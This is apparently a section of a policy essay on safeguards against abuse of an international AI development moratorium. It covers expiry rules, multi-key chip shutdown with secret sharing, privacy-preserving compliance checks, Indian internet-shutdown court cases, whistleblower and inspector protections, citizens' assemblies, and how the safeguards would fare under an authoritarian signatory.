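An expiry date forces officials to ask again for a power they could otherwise keep by default, and it matters a great deal whom they have to ask. American presidents renew national emergencies themselves, which is how the one declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted so long. In South Africa, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension, of up to three months, needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60% of the members. A ruling party with 55% of the seats could therefore extend an emergency once, but would then need votes from other parties.

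Indian internet shutdowns show how officials can get round a time limit. Rules that took effect in November 2024 cap any suspension at 15 days. *Assessing Legality of Internet Shutdown Orders in India Under the Telecom Act*, a review by the digital rights group SFLC.in, found that authorities in Assam were still cutting off services "until further orders". Officials could also comply with the cap but issue a new order on the sixteenth day. A stronger rule would limit the total days of suspension in a year.

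Expiry dates can weaken enforcement if a divided parliament fails to renew a power in time, or if developers prepare to race as the date approaches. Governments could reduce this risk by letting some powers last longer than others. The limit on training might last five years, while any order against a service already in use would lapse within days. The service would then resume while the training limit continued to hold back the race.

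Chips that stop working unless their licences are renewed raise a similar problem, because a missed renewal would disable computing for hospitals and newspapers as well as for a violator. One compromise is to make only the fast links between large groups of chips depend on renewal. A missed renewal would then obstruct large training runs but leave existing services running.

### Several keys

A remote switch is less dangerous if no single government can use it. For example, the United States, China, the European Union, India and Brazil could each hold a key, and chips would accept a shutdown order only if three of the five approved it.

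Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, is one way to do this. To split the secret number 7, a designer could choose a curve that starts at 7, such as

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The five holders receive its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three points determine the curve. For example, the holders of 12, 21 and 34 can recover the secret as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two points are not enough, because a different curve passes through them for every possible secret. In the real method, which uses remainders after division by a large prime number, two holders learn nothing about the secret.

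A drawback of secret sharing is that whoever assembles the code once can use it again. It would be safer if each holder signed every order separately and the chip checked that the order had three valid signatures. ICANN, the organisation that manages internet names, uses a comparable rule. At each of its two secure sites, at least three of seven trusted outsiders must take part before anyone can use the master key that protects the naming system.

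The table shows how different rules perform if each holder independently has a 10% chance of approving an abusive order and a 90% chance of approving a justified one.

| Approval required | Abusive order passes | Justified order passes |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |
| Both of two | 1% | 81% |

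Requiring three of five holders to agree does well in both columns, because it takes three corrupt holders to force an abusive shutdown and three obstructive ones to block a justified one. Requiring all five prevents abuse almost completely but lets any one holder protect a violator. The MIRI draft has the same weakness because the United States and China must both agree.

These figures depend on the holders deciding independently. If three of them always voted together, they would in effect be a single holder, and the chance of an abusive shutdown would return to 10%. Governments might also trade favours, each approving shutdowns that the others wanted. The scheme prevents quick, remote and selective control by a few officials, but a government can still cut the electricity to a building on its own territory without keys.

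Under a three-of-five rule, an order takes effect when the third holder approves it. If the five holders took 2, 5, 9, 20 and 48 hours to approve, the order would take effect after 9 hours, compared with 48 if all had to agree. A violator using ten million H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 28 hours, so waiting for all five could be too slow. The agreement could let one holder suspend a new training run for 72 hours while the others decided. A false alarm would delay the developer by three days. Nobody should have that emergency power over services in use, because a 72-hour suspension could cover an election.

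### Checks that reveal only compliance

Inspectors cannot pass on information they never receive, so an ideal check would reveal whether a cluster had broken the limit but nothing about its users, data or models. Power readings come closest to this at present, although researchers have tested them mainly on single chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might eventually do better. A company could publish a fingerprint of its computing records, then prove that no training run in those records exceeded 10^24 FLOP without letting anyone read them. Such proofs are still far too slow for this use. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed one piece of text correctly, a task that takes an AI chip less than a second. The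 proof would also apply only to the records the company supplied, so inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips.

Until such methods are ready, inspectors would need physical access to data centres. This creates a privacy risk because they could see more than a sensor that reports only whether the site complies. Governments can also pressure or bribe inspectors. Waiting for better technology would protect privacy but give developers more time to build dangerous models.

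Secrecy can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If a sealed device reports that a newspaper has trained an illegal model and reveals nothing else, the newspaper has no evidence to use in its defense. It should be able to open its records to a neutral examiner and keep its existing services running during the review. A real violator would use the same right to delay, so that right should not cover the disputed training run.

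### What judicial review achieved in India

In August 2019 the Indian government cut off phone and internet services in Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, challenged the restrictions, saying they had kept her from publishing for two months.

The Supreme Court of India (2020) decided *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* on 10 January 2020. It held that the constitution protects free speech on the internet and set conditions for future shutdowns:

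- The authorities must publish every order, so that people can challenge it.
- A shutdown must be temporary and proportionate to the threat.
- A committee must review it at least every seven working days.
- Courts can review it too.

The judges considered publication essential because judicial review would be "crippled" if an order gave no reasons or the public never saw it. They did not restore internet service, but told the authorities to review their own orders and consider allowing online access to hospital services, limited banking and other essential services. As Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020) explains, a complete shutdown remained lawful if temporary, necessary and proportionate. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020), in *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, call the ruling a missed opportunity because it gave no immediate relief to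 the region's 12.5 million people.

Secret evidence weakened the review. The government's lawyer offered to show the judges confidential documents but objected to letting the petitioners see some of them. A lawyer for the petitioners said the court could assume the intelligence existed. The judges did, and never examined whether it was strong enough to justify the restrictions. A company or newspaper challenging an AI shutdown would probably face the same problem, since the US government's order against Anthropic's models also cited national security without giving details.

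In May 2020 the court considered the slow 2G service that had replaced the blackout. According to its judgment, petitioners argued that the government had never set up the required review committee. Law and Other Things' *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases* reports that the judges again issued no binding directions and referred the matter to a committee of senior officials. This left the government to review its own restrictions. Fast mobile internet returned in February 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began.

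Later compliance was poor. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) cites figures showing that 18 Indian states shut down the internet at least once between 2020 and 2022, and that 11 of them did not publish their orders. People could request an unpublished order, but officials had up to 30 days to reply, and by then the shutdown was usually over. The 2024 rules formally require publication but provide no meaningful penalty for failing to publish. SFLC.in found that officials still sent most orders only to government departments and telecom companies. Several states still cited laws that the new rules had replaced. *PIL In Delhi High Court Challenges Internet Shutdown Around Jantar Mantar* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports on a July 2026 petition that was still seeking the publication of shutdown orders more than six years after the *Bhasin* ruling.

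Publishing shutdown orders helps guard against abuse. In 2022 West Bengal cut off the internet to prevent cheating in school exams, and published its order only after someone went to court. Maheshwari and Daka report that the High Court then read the order, found the shutdown disproportionate and suspended it.

Courts can also act quickly. On 10 October 2026 the government cut off mobile internet for 24 hours within four kilometres of Raisina Hill in central Delhi, according to Business Standard's *Govt apologises to SC over October 10 Delhi curbs, denies wilful defiance* (2026). Protesters planned to demonstrate that day against the chief election commissioner. The Supreme Court held a special Sunday sitting the next day and ordered the restrictions lifted, Mathrubhumi reported. The home secretary, facing contempt proceedings, apologised unconditionally, according to Open Magazine's *Delhi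 protest* (2026). But the government called the shutdown proportionate and asked the court to allow future ones that followed the law (IANS's *Govt defends Oct 10 Delhi internet shutdown before SC* (2026)).

The court took a day to act in 2026, compared with five months in the Kashmir case, but was still too late for the protest. *Bhasin* gave later judges a standard and may have prevented some shutdowns, though nobody can count those. Governments still used short shutdowns when it mattered most to them.

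An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by requiring a judge's approval before officials cut off a service in use. It could also give companies a legal right to ignore unpublished orders, which would give officials a strong reason to publish them. A hearing might warn a violator, so a judge could hear urgent cases in private and release the order once it took effect. If these rules applied only to existing services, they would slow enforcement against new training very little.

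### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Judges can rule on an abuse of power only if someone tells them what happened. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A secret court that normally heard only the government's side had been approving the programme since 2006. Two years after the leak, an ordinary appeals court ruled the programme unlawful and Congress ended it. Snowden faced criminal charges and settled in Russia, and his example probably discourages other whistleblowers.

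An AI agreement should protect whistleblowers who report false accusations or politically motivated shutdowns, as well as those who report illegal training. They would need a reporting channel outside their own government, and perhaps asylum. Someone could use the channel to leak model weights or invent a complaint, so it should accept evidence of abuse but not the models themselves.

Inspectors also need protection from government pressure. Karpf finds that embedded evaluators lack legal backing. Such backing would give them more authority, but a government that can dismiss inspectors can also tell them what to find. Fixed terms and pay from an international budget would make inspectors harder to control. The MIRI draft already requires both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve some training runs. Requiring both to approve findings of violation would make it harder for either government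 to invent a violation against its own critics, but it would also let either government block a finding against a real violator.

### A citizens' assembly

Even well-supervised powers may lack public consent. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions about AI without political accountability. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place.

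In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Noema, September 2026), Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They describe the AI race as a stag hunt and argue that the players need verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They doubt that evaluators engaged by the companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival government.

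Such an assembly would mainly guard against unaccountable control by companies or a few governments. It could also assess whether the public supports developing superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recounts that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The statement did not specify how to measure public support, and an assembly that had heard the evidence would be a better measure than a poll.

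In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that citizens' assemblies are too slow and unspecialised to diagnose technical incidents, and that some of the necessary information would be dangerous to share. Xiyue considers them very well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept. On that view, an assembly could help decide whether to renew a moratorium or raise its compute threshold, but should not make urgent decisions about whether to stop a particular training run.

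Landemore's earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, suggests a faster first step, in which AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from the technology. This could produce a draft set of principles within months. Online discussions between people would then test the draft, and national assemblies and a final global assembly could amend or replace it. Anthropic set some precedent for consultation on this scale in 2025, when it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week.

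Landemore concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity, that models' values are often more extreme than the average person's, and that a few companies would control the process. The last problem is serious because the proposal is meant to reduce those companies' influence. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

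The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the emphasis that Landemore and others place on randomly chosen assemblies. It favors studying the lasting publics that shape how people behave together. This matters for a moratorium because a political movement can keep watching a government for years after an assembly disbands.

Great powers might not accept the result of a global citizens' assembly. If organisers chose 150 people at random from the whole world, about 27 would come from India, 26 from China and only 6 from the United States. Governments can also ignore an assembly's advice. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. Landemore expects a global AI constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce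 but which has gained influence over decades, and a moratorium may need public consent much sooner.

### A signatory without independent courts

China would have to be part of any effective moratorium, and its courts answer to the Communist Party. In 2017, China's chief justice publicly told judges to reject judicial independence. Safeguards that depend on a government obeying its own judges would therefore provide very little protection there.

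| Safeguard | What would still work |
|---|---|
| Scope limits | Those built into equipment, but not those that exist only in law |
| Expiry | Only where foreign parties control renewal |
| Several keys | Protection against remote shutdown, but not against police or orders to companies |
| Limits on information | Devices that collect little, if foreign experts can examine them |
| Courts and published orders | Almost nothing |
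| Inspectors | Foreign inspectors could find secret state projects but would do little for dissidents |
| Whistleblowers | Only people who can report in secret or leave the country |
| Citizens' assembly | Some pressure from abroad, since members inside the country could not speak freely |

An authoritarian government already has the power to silence people without a moratorium. Chinese authorities, for example, can order a company to withdraw a chatbot without any treaty. The safeguards would need to keep the moratorium from making repression easier, which it could do by giving such governments selective remote switches or detailed records of what people ask their AI systems.

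Governments could also misuse information about people abroad. The MIRI draft would give the Chinese and American governments everything its technical body learned, which could include the names of exiled researchers and whistleblowers. The body could instead keep those names to itself and give governments only evidence of a violation. This would slow investigations, because national intelligence agencies could not question the sources directly.

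The same concern affects the design of equipment for every country, since China and the United States are each unlikely to accept switches that the other does not have to install. An agreement that protected people in both countries would therefore rely on counting chips, slowing the links between chips and measuring electricity use, with no remote switch for services in use. If either government broke the agreement at home, foreigners could not turn off its chips and would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or the threat to resume their own development.
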